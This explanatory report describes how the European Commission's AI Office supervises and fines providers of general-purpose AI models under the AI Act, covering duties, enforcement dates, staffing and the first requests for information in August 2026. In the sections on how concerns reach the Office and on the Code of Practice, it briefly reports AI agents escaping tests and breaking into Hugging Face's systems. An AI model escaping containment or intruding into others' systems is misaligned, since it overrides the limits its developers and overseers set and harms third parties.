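# How the European Commission supervises and fines providers of general-purpose AI models

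## Who is bound, by what duties, and since when

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, places duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces those duties through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from these companies, test their models, require them to change or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

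The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its articles concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool that screens job applicants. Chapter V concerns the models on which many such products run. National authorities enforce the rules for most of the systems and the Commission enforces those for the models, which Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls a hybrid enforcement model. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The omnibus changed how the Commission and national authorities divide responsibility for AI systems, but it did not change the duties of model providers or the Commission's powers over them.

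### Which models and which companies

Article 3 of the Act contains the definitions. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reprints the text with every amendment marked. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition covers these models however they are released, whether through a paid interface for developers or as a free download. Models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping fall outside the definition until it places them on the market.

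A provider is a person, company or public body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. "Placing on the market" means first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The definition applies wherever the provider is based, so it includes an American or Chinese developer that offers its model in the EU.

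A developer that builds its model into its own product and sells that product in the EU is also bound, because Recital 97 in the Act's preamble treats the model as placed on the EU market. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs an online guide to the Act, cites this recital and thinks the same logic could apply to a developer that releases a model only outside the EU, if another company then builds it into a product and brings the product to the EU. It says this reading is still unconfirmed in practice.

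Providers of a smaller group of models, those with systemic risk, have heavier duties. These models have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The concern is large-scale harm, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale.

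Capability is hard to measure, so the Act also uses training computation as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) in total. A computing cluster that sustains a billion billion of these operations a second would pass that threshold in about 116 days.

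The definition and the proxy can diverge, because the definition depends on the most advanced models at the time, while the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it through a delegated act, a piece of secondary legislation that the Commission itself adopts. As computing gets cheaper, more models will cross 10^25 operations while lagging well behind the best, so the Act lets providers contest the classification. The Commission can also designate a very capable model that took less computation to train. It does so by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

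The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability test or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Developers budget their computation in advance, so the notice can be due before training has finished. With the notification, the provider may submit arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the test. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if it fails to persuade the Commission, the classification stands. The Commission may also designate a model without a notification. A provider whose model was designated under the Act's listed criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

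### What providers must do

Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must have:

- technical documentation of the model, covering training, testing and the results of evaluations, which the AI Office and national authorities can request;
- information for companies that build the model into their own systems, good enough for them to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act;
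- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the opt-outs with which rightsholders reserve their works;
- a public and "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers must also cooperate with the Commission and the national authorities as necessary. If a provider releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces) and information on its architecture and use, the provider needs only the copyright policy and the training summary from this list. This exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

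Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative must verify that the provider has drawn up the documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answer requests from the AI Office, which may address the representative instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaching the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. The open-source exemption applies here too, again except for models with systemic risk.

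Article 55 adds further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must secure the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.

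A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not include near misses. It refers to AI systems, although the duty to report under Article 55 falls on the providers of models.

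The Commission checks compliance after a model is released; these articles do not require providers to get permission first. The duties are broad, and terms such as "adequate" cybersecurity leave much to judgment. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice or by other means that the Commission finds adequate.

### Three dates

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the year in between as one of support, in which the AI Office received information from providers and talked with them about compliance. Most of the duties are continuing (providers must keep documentation up to date, for instance), so a provider that ignored them during the first year and still ignores them is in breach today.

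Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

For now, the Commission has to check each model's release date before enforcing the rules. A company can be answerable for its newest model and not yet for an older one, even if both run in the same product. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which of their models the rules already cover and to record their reasoning. The grace period probably makes little difference for frontier models, since the leading developers replace their best models within months. It mostly protects older models that remain in service.

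Two points remain uncertain. The first is when an updated version of a model becomes a new model. The Act counts from a model's first supply, but its definitions do not settle this question, and before August 2027 the answer can determine whether a provider has any duties at all. The second is whether the AI Office can already evaluate older models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk without suspecting a breach, and one could argue that this power already covers older models. The European Commission seems to disagree, since its published answers to common questions give 2 August 2027 as the date from which the Act will apply to those models.

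The exemption for general-purpose AI models that were on the market before their rules started to apply is temporary. High-risk AI systems, the category with the strictest rules for products, are treated more leniently. A system that is on the market before its rules start to apply generally stays exempt as long as its design does not change significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030.

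### Why the Commission enforces alone

Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" Chapter V and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Office is not a separate agency, and any reference to it in the Act legally means the Commission.

*Recital 162*, DATUREX's copy of the relevant part of the AI Act's preamble, gives the official reason for central supervision, which is to make the best use of "centralised Union expertise and synergies at Union level". There are also practical reasons. The same model is available in all 27 member states at once, and few public bodies employ people who can evaluate one. If each country ran its own inquiry, a provider might face 27 different interpretations of adequate risk mitigation. The drawback is that no national authority can step in if the Commission is slow or reluctant.

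National authorities have a limited role, mainly through the market surveillance authorities, which supervise products. These may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model where that is necessary and proportionate for their own work. If a market surveillance authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for it, and the Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. Model providers must also give national authorities their technical documentation on request and, "as appropriate", report serious incidents to them.

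The right to complain is divided in a similar way. A company that builds its own system on somebody else's model may complain directly to the Commission, which has opened a channel for this (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). Everyone else has only the general right, under Article 85, to complain to a market surveillance authority. The Future of Life Institute notes that the wording of Article 85 does not limit such complaints to AI systems. If the authorities accept that reading, which nobody has yet confirmed, a private person could complain about a model to their national authority, which could then ask the Commission to act.

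### What the AI omnibus added

The original Act already let the AI Office monitor and supervise an AI system based on a general-purpose model if the same provider had developed both. In doing so, the Office had the powers of a market surveillance authority. The provision did not make this role exclusive, and it did not mention corporate groups.

The omnibus changed both points. The European Parliament adopted it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Under the new Article 75, the Office has sole authority over AI systems based on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or providers within the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group), developed both the system and the model. It also has sole authority over AI systems that are part of a very large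 online platform or very large online search engine, or that themselves qualify as one. The Commission designates these platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and already supervises them under that law.

Systems from the same provider or group stay with national authorities in four cases:

- systems related to products under EU product-safety laws, such as medical devices;
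- systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems that law enforcement, border or financial institutions provide, in so far as financial supervisors oversee them under the Act's special rule on market surveillance;
- systems for the administration of justice.

In the text, these exceptions apply only to the rule on same-provider systems, not to the rule on platforms. The European Data Protection Supervisor still supervises AI systems that EU institutions use. The Office's competence covers the provider of a system. It covers a deployer (an organisation that uses the system in its work) only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking.

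| What is under scrutiny | Who supervises |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| A chatbot from the company that developed its model, or from a sister company | The AI Office, outside the four exceptions |
| An AI assistant inside a very large online platform | The AI Office |
| A product that an unrelated company builds on the same model | National authorities, unless it is part of a very large platform |
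| An unrelated bank's or employer's use of the chatbot | National authorities |

The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union justify the change by the reach of these systems and a wish for coherent supervision. A chatbot's behaviour depends heavily on the model behind it, so it makes sense for one supervisor to oversee both. For platforms, however, the omnibus lets officials use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

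The Office's powers also differ between systems and models. For systems, the new Articles 75a to 75d include on-site inspections, in which officials may enter business premises, copy records and question staff. Articles 88 to 94, which govern models, contain no power to enter premises. A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system in the Office's remit can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why.

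The new competence has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, but much of what it will cover is not yet in force. The omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. For now, the Office's work on systems mostly concerns prohibited practices and transparency duties, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Since 2 December 2026, the prohibitions have also covered systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The omnibus entitles the Office to adequate resources for enforcement, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount depends on the EU's budget negotiations.

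## How the AI Office supervises providers day to day

The AI Office does most of its supervising without using formal powers. Providers send it documents, its staff ask questions about them, and the two sides discuss what the provider should improve. The Commission calls these exchanges technical compliance dialogues. It began holding them in the year before it could force providers to answer, and it still prefers to work this way.

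### Technical compliance dialogues

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on the European Commission's help desk for the Act, describes the dialogues as "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. It says that after the change of August 2026 the Office would continue the dialogues and "if anything, intensify" them. The legal basis is broad, since Article 89 of the Act, reprinted on ai-act-law.eu, lets the Office take "the necessary actions" to monitor whether providers comply, including whether they adhere to approved codes of practice.

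A dialogue builds on documents the provider has already had to produce. For a model with systemic risk, the first is the notification to the Commission. A provider that follows the safety chapter of the Code of Practice also gives the Office two longer documents. The framework sets out how the company assesses and limits systemic risks in general. The model report describes the risks the company looked for in a particular model, how it tested for them, the safeguards it added, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

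The talks are about whether those practices are good enough. Suppose a company has tested whether its model can explain a cyberattack, but not what the model does with software tools and internet access. The Office could ask why, and the company could run the missing test or argue that it is unnecessary. The answer is seldom in the Act's text, and specialists can probably settle the question faster in conversation than through legal letters.

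The Act also provides for a more formal exchange, the structured dialogue. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the Office may open one before it seeks access to a model or orders a provider to take measures. If the provider offers commitments on a systemic risk in a dialogue held before such an order, the Commission can make them legally binding. It cannot do this with promises made in a technical compliance dialogue. The fines for incomplete or misleading information also apply to formal requests, so a provider risks little by being vague in those informal talks, although refusing to take part might breach its general duty to cooperate.

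The Commission says that the Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues "are not sufficient". It gives no deadline and doesn't list signs that a dialogue has failed, so the Office has a lot of discretion. Wilson Sonsini (2026) finds it hard to predict how the Office will use that discretion, and notes that the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have both called for strong enforcement.

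Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as EU representative for model providers, calls the Office's approach before August 2026 "very cooperative". But in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, three weeks after the Office's powers took effect. The Office evidently does not think it must exhaust informal talks before it sends written questions.

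The AI Office's preference for talking is practical because a small office learns more from a willing company than from a defensive one, and a company can fix a weak test procedure long before a legal case about it would end. But outsiders see little of these talks, so they cannot easily tell whether a dialogue improved a company's safeguards. Christoph warns that if structured dialogues yield only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office is unwilling to confront them. This risk is greater in informal talks, where even a precise assurance is not binding.

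### The Code of Practice as the yardstick

Both sides need something to measure a provider's practices against, and in most dialogues that is the Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states coordinate their work on the Act, have confirmed that providers can use it to demonstrate compliance. It has three chapters:

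- Transparency, which includes a standard form for documenting a model;
- Copyright, which gives practical ways to meet the duty to have a copyright policy;
- Safety and Security, which sets out practices for managing systemic risks and matters only for the few providers whose models pose them.

In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small European developers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and three of the main Chinese developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, have not signed at all.

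Signing the Code changes how the Office treats a company. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says that it will focus enforcement for providers that adhere to the Code on whether they keep to it, and that they benefit from "increased trust". A company that opts out of one chapter loses this benefit for the duties that chapter covers. The Commission also said that if a company had not put every measure in place immediately after signing, the Office would regard it as acting in good faith and help it catch up. Companies that signed in the summer of 2025 can hardly rely on that allowance now.

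Other providers must report their measures to the Office and show how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares the measures with those in the Code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout the models' life, including questions about later modifications. The Commission says this is because it knows less about how these companies work.

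Because of the gap analysis, the Code also affects companies that haven't signed it. Meta can reject the Code, but if it follows the Commission's suggestion, it will still explain, measure by measure, where its own practice differs. It can argue that a different method works as well or better, but it can't easily keep the Office from using the Code as the starting point. Christoph thinks that if the Office makes the difference in treatment visible, companies such as Meta will have a real reason to sign.

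The Commission can still question companies that have signed the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, and both have had to answer its questions about AI agents that broke out of tests. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and when the text of the Code changes, the Commission invites them to sign the new version. The Office has to review the Code at least every two years. If it proposes much stricter measures after a review, some companies might stay with the old text or leave, so the Office has a reason to keep the signatories' support. Signatories discuss how to apply the Code in the Signatory Taskforce, a standing forum that the Office chairs.

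### How concerns reach the Office

The Office gets much of its information from providers, through notifications, model reports and the incident reports that the Act requires after serious harm. It receives these documents without anyone having to complain, but the provider decides what goes into them and, to some extent, when to send them. This weakness showed in July 2026, after AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, also urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

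The AI Office can also receive information from outside. The scientific panel can alert it to systemic risks, and national authorities can pass on what they find. Everyone else can use the European Commission's three reporting channels, which it listed in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) when enforcement began.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Can the sender stay anonymous? |
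|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises | No |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model's provider | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Breaches involving models, or systems in the Office's remit | Yes |

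The public complaint tool is the easiest to use but the least useful against a model provider. A complainant fills in a form in any official EU language, names the country where the incident occurred and describes the alleged breach. The Office treats the complaint confidentially and tells the sender if it is outside the Office's remit. With the sender's consent, it may pass the complaint to a national authority. But the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers. A user can therefore report a chatbot that conceals that it is a machine, but a novelist who believes that the company behind it ignores copyright opt-outs cannot use the form, because the duty to respect them is in Article 53.

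Such a person could instead try a national market surveillance authority, if the Future of Life Institute is right that the general right to complain extends to models. The Commission's form suggests that the Commission reads the right more narrowly, but it does not settle the question. The national route was also slow to open. According to a European Parliament briefing that Gao cites, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance by March 2026, well after the August 2025 deadline. Citizens can also raise concerns informally. A Commission official has said the Office watches for these, but citizens have no right to a reply.

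Downstream providers can complain about the models themselves. Under Article 89, a complaint must give a contact point for the model's provider, describe the facts, name the provisions at issue, and explain why the complainant believes that provider has breached them. The European Commission also asks complainants to show that they qualify as downstream providers and encourages them to attach evidence.

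A company that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model quickly finds out if the documentation is too thin to work with, but it may know nothing about how the provider secured the model or tested it for dangerous capabilities. Complaining can also be risky, because the company depends on the provider for its own product and has to identify itself to the Office. The Office promises confidentiality, but a detailed complaint about a particular integration could reveal who wrote it. For these reasons, the Office will probably receive more complaints about documentation than about systemic risk.

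Insiders are the most likely source of information about systemic risk, since they can know about a skipped test or a weak safeguard that appears in no report. The Commission launched the whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use it. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that senders can attach documents and that a secure inbox lets the Office ask them follow-up questions while they stay anonymous. Without follow-up, an anonymous tip often has too little detail to act on.

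At first, anonymity was the main safeguard for whistleblowers. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* notes that legal protection against retaliation would not begin until August 2026, a gap the Commission acknowledged. That protection now applies, but it may do little for an engineer employed under Californian law, and many of the people who know most about frontier models work in the United States.

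### Staff and money

At the end of July 2026, a Commission official told Soares (2026), for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office had 145 people in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Those two teams matter most to model providers and make up about half of the Office's staff. The other units on the European Commission's chart of the Office deal with matters such as robotics, innovation policy and health.

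Other counts of the safety team are close to this one. Two days earlier, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In September the New York Times reported about 40, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. These figures probably all describe the same unit at slightly different times. If so, it did not grow much in the first two months of enforcement.

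The Commission has proposed 38 additional employees for the new enforcement tasks. It has also invited applications from contract agents, who are not permanent officials, to join the enforcement team. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 openings during 2027, which are probably largely the same posts. The plans depend on the EU's 2027 budget and, later, on its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. Even if the posts are funded, most of the new staff will arrive after the first half-year of enforcement, and they will need time to learn the work.

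Outside estimates of what the Office needs are much higher. Pour Demain, a think tank, judged the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Christoph reports. In an opinion piece that the European Business Review republished, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, called for more than 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of the following year. The units had 72 people in July 2026 and would have 110 if they received all 38 proposed posts. The omnibus has also given the Office many AI systems to supervise in addition to the models.

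The Commission's team for the Digital Services Act had an easier start. Christoph notes that it could draw on a larger staff and years of experience enforcing competition law, whereas the AI Office is building an unfamiliar technical skill. The Digital Services Act also lets the Commission charge the largest platforms an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them. The AI Act has no such fee for model providers, so the Office has to compete for money in the general budget.

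Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures that Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cited in 2025. The British government also freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy, which made hiring easier. At least two people moved there from the AI Office in 2025. The comparison is limited because the figures are for the early period and the two bodies do different jobs. The institute researches and tests models but cannot fine a developer, while the Office also has to build cases that would survive in court, which is a reason for it to have more people than the institute.

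Besides its own staff, the Office can call on the scientific panel's 60 independent experts. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to support its testing and evaluation. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Office's parent department in the Commission, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. But people who can properly evaluate a frontier model are scarce everywhere, and Christoph considers the pool of qualified independent evaluators even thinner than the Office's own staff.

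### Can the Office check what it is told?

The main criticism of the Office in its first months was that it was too slow. Before the powers took effect, a group of researchers and civil-society organisations urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, so she wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models.

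By early October Voss, a political ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, was saying publicly that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. According to Uuk's summary of his remarks to POLITICO, he argued that the Commission's working methods do not suit a technology that changes so fast. This complaint differs from the one in his opinion piece, and more staff would not necessarily resolve it, because an office with 200 people could still take months to clear a letter through the Commission's hierarchy.

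In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as how much computation a company used and the results of its evaluations.

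Providers calculate their own models' training computation, which helps determine whether a model counts as posing systemic risk. Evaluation results are the core of a model report, and they depend heavily on how hard the testers tried. A company that gives its model poor tools and a short time limit may honestly report that the model failed at a dangerous task. A closer reading of the report will not always reveal the weak testing, so somebody has to run the test again, with access to the model, enough computing power and staff who know how to get the best performance out of it.

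The staff shortage affects some parts of the work much more than others. About 40 specialists can read the model reports of a few frontier developers and ask informed questions about them, but they probably could not also repeat the important tests on every major release. Touzet's advice to concentrate on a few companies would help, but it would mean largely trusting smaller providers to comply.

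In public, the Commission has mostly responded by insisting that the Act is powerful enough because it makes companies assess and mitigate risks under threat of massive fines or even bans, as AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports. The critics were mostly asking the Commission to use the Act, which that description, though fair, doesn't address. Virkkunen's replies address this more directly. She told Parliament that from August 2026 requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would be mandatory, so the Office would no longer depend on a company's goodwill for the material it needs to check a claim. In the autumn she promised that the EU would keep enforcing its rules and called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations. Sharing test results with them, including Britain's institute, could save the Office from repeating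 some tests itself.

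## Requests for information and the first ones sent

A request for information is a written demand for documents or answers, and a provider has a legal duty to respond. It was the first formal power the Commission used against model providers. The Commission cannot inspect a model provider's premises, and the law firm Orrick (2024) points out that it also has no direct power to interview staff or take statements. It can do all of these under the Digital Services Act. With model providers, it therefore relies mostly on written requests, apart from testing the models.

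### How a request works

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 already require, which the provider should be able to send quickly. The Commission can also ask for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". That could include internal test results, a list of the staff who can copy a model's weights, or written answers to questions that no existing document covers.

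The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the proceedings regulation, sets out the procedure in more detail. It also covers information that a company shares in real time through a software interface, and lets the Commission decide how and for how long the company shares it. In principle, the Commission could use this to track how often a model's safeguards block dangerous requests, though it has not announced any such arrangement.

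The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue before the Commission sends a request, but it doesn't have to. The Commission can also send a request without having opened a case against the provider. Even then, the request restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can fine the provider for the conduct under investigation.

The letter must give:

- the legal basis and the purpose of the request;
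- the information required;
- the deadline;
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The stated purpose matters most in a dispute, because it is hard to judge whether a question is "necessary" without knowing what it is for. In a 2016 competition case, the Court of Justice annulled a request to the cement maker HeidelbergCement because the Commission had explained its purpose too vaguely.

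The Act sets no minimum or maximum for the deadline for answering a request. The proceedings regulation requires the Commission to consider the facts and the interests of those concerned when it sets the deadline. It also allows the Commission to grant more time if the provider asks before the deadline and gives good reasons, and if a later answer would not harm the investigation.

Under Article 91, the Commission sends the request, but the article does not specify which official signs it. The proceedings regulation only requires a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equal to a handwritten one, on documents sent digitally to or from the Commission. If the Commission cannot verify the signature on a reply, it treats the reply as not received but gives the sender a chance to correct the problem.

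The provider or its EU representative must answer. Lawyers may answer on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for their answers, including any omissions.

The scientific panel can also prompt a request. It cannot send one itself, so it has to give the Commission a reasoned case that it needs the information for its own tasks, such as warning of systemic risks. The Commission decides whether to send the request, and may do so only if access to the information is necessary and proportionate for those tasks. This route could be useful when the panel sees signs of a new danger but has no particular reason to think the provider has broken the law.

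### What a provider can hold back

A provider cannot refuse to answer just because the information is a business secret. Articles 53 and 55 cover documentation that contains trade secrets, and Article 78 requires the Commission to keep them confidential. Article 78 also limits requests to data that are strictly necessary, so a provider can argue against very broad questions. The information can be sensitive, since a full account of how a company protects its model weights, for example, would also help someone planning to steal them.

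The proceedings regulation contains further protection, but its rule against disclosure covers information the Commission obtains for proceedings it has already opened. For answers sent earlier, a provider must rely mainly on Article 78. Once proceedings are open, the Commission can ask a company to mark its secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

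The Act says much less about other grounds for refusal. Its one article on the procedural rights of model providers, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, borrows a provision from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. That provision covers matters such as the reasons for a decision and the right to be heard before it. It does not mention confidential legal advice or self-incrimination, so the limits here must come from the case law on competition investigations. The EU courts have not yet applied that case law to the AI Act, but they very likely will, because they based it on general rights of defence.

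Legal privilege, which protects communications between a client and a lawyer, is narrower in that case law than many American companies would expect. It covers communications with an independent lawyer entitled to practise in the European Economic Area, if they concern the client's rights of defence. It does not cover advice from in-house lawyers, as the Court confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* in 2010. If a company's in-house lawyers in San Francisco wrote in a memo that they doubted the model's security met the AI Act's standard, the company probably could not withhold the memo as privileged.

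The rule on self-incrimination comes from *Orkem*, a 1989 judgment about a suspected cartel in the plastics industry. The Court held that the Commission can make a company state facts and hand over existing documents, even if these help to prove an infringement. The Commission cannot force the company to give answers that would amount to admitting an infringement the Commission has to prove. The Court therefore let the Commission ask factual questions about meetings between producers but annulled questions that would have made Orkem admit its part in fixing prices.

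Under this distinction, the Commission could ask an AI provider who had access to a model's weights on a certain date and what controls were in place, but the provider could decline to explain why its security had been inadequate. The distinction is less helpful for the duties to keep documents. If the Commission asks for a copyright policy and the company has none, saying so states a fact but also comes very close to admitting a breach. The courts would probably accept the question, since the law requires the policy to exist.

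A provider may also reply that the duties do not yet apply to a particular model because it was on the EU market before 2 August 2025. That could justify not having the documents but not ignoring the letter, especially since the Commission may need the provider's answer to establish the release date.

### The letters of 24 August

The first requests went out on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. He concludes from the requests that the Office expects providers to have used the preceding year to work out which rules cover them, prepare their documents, appoint a representative, and either sign the Code of Practice or find another way to comply.

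Virkkunen described the questions two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some concerned safety and security at developers of the most advanced models. The Commission wanted to know how they secure their models, and the buildings and machines that hold them, to prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

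The Commission also asked how much access these companies give external evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. An evaluator who can use only the public version of a chatbot may never see how the model behaves without its filters. Article 55 does not expressly require providers to let outsiders evaluate their models, but the Code of Practice calls for independent evaluators in many cases. The Commission therefore seems to be measuring companies partly against the Code.

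The requests followed the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Virkkunen listed broader topics. They mostly concerned theft, outside scrutiny and released models. They dealt less directly with whether a company can contain a model during its own tests.

She said the Commission did not send this request to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. A company may therefore have received a letter only because the Office knew too little about it, and a company that received none may have answered the same questions in earlier talks.

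The other requests concerned copyright and training data. Euractiv had found that many providers gave little or no information about their training data. The Commission sent formal letters to developers that had not published the required summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

A missing summary is much easier to prove than weak security. Officials can check the company's website for one, although they must also check when the model reached the market. Judging whether a published summary is "sufficiently detailed" takes more work, and the Office may need to ask what the company left out.

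### Dates, numbers and names

Mätzler's date of 24 August for the requests is more reliable than 1 September, the date given in some press reports, including Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Mätzler's firm represents providers, and Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to an AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

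Reports differ on whether the figure of more than 30 companies covers both sets of questions or only those on copyright. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions and treated the security questions as separate. On the same day, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cited a Commission spokesman who said the two sets together went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. AFP also gives more than 30 as the total.

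Both counts can be right if most or all of the companies that received security questions also received questions about copyright. Mätzler describes the Article 55 questions as an addition for some recipients, which supports this reading. More than 30 is therefore the best figure for the whole round, and the number of companies that received security questions is unknown. The Code had 21 signatories in September, so at least ten of the recipients had not signed it.

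The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Virkkunen confirmed only that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

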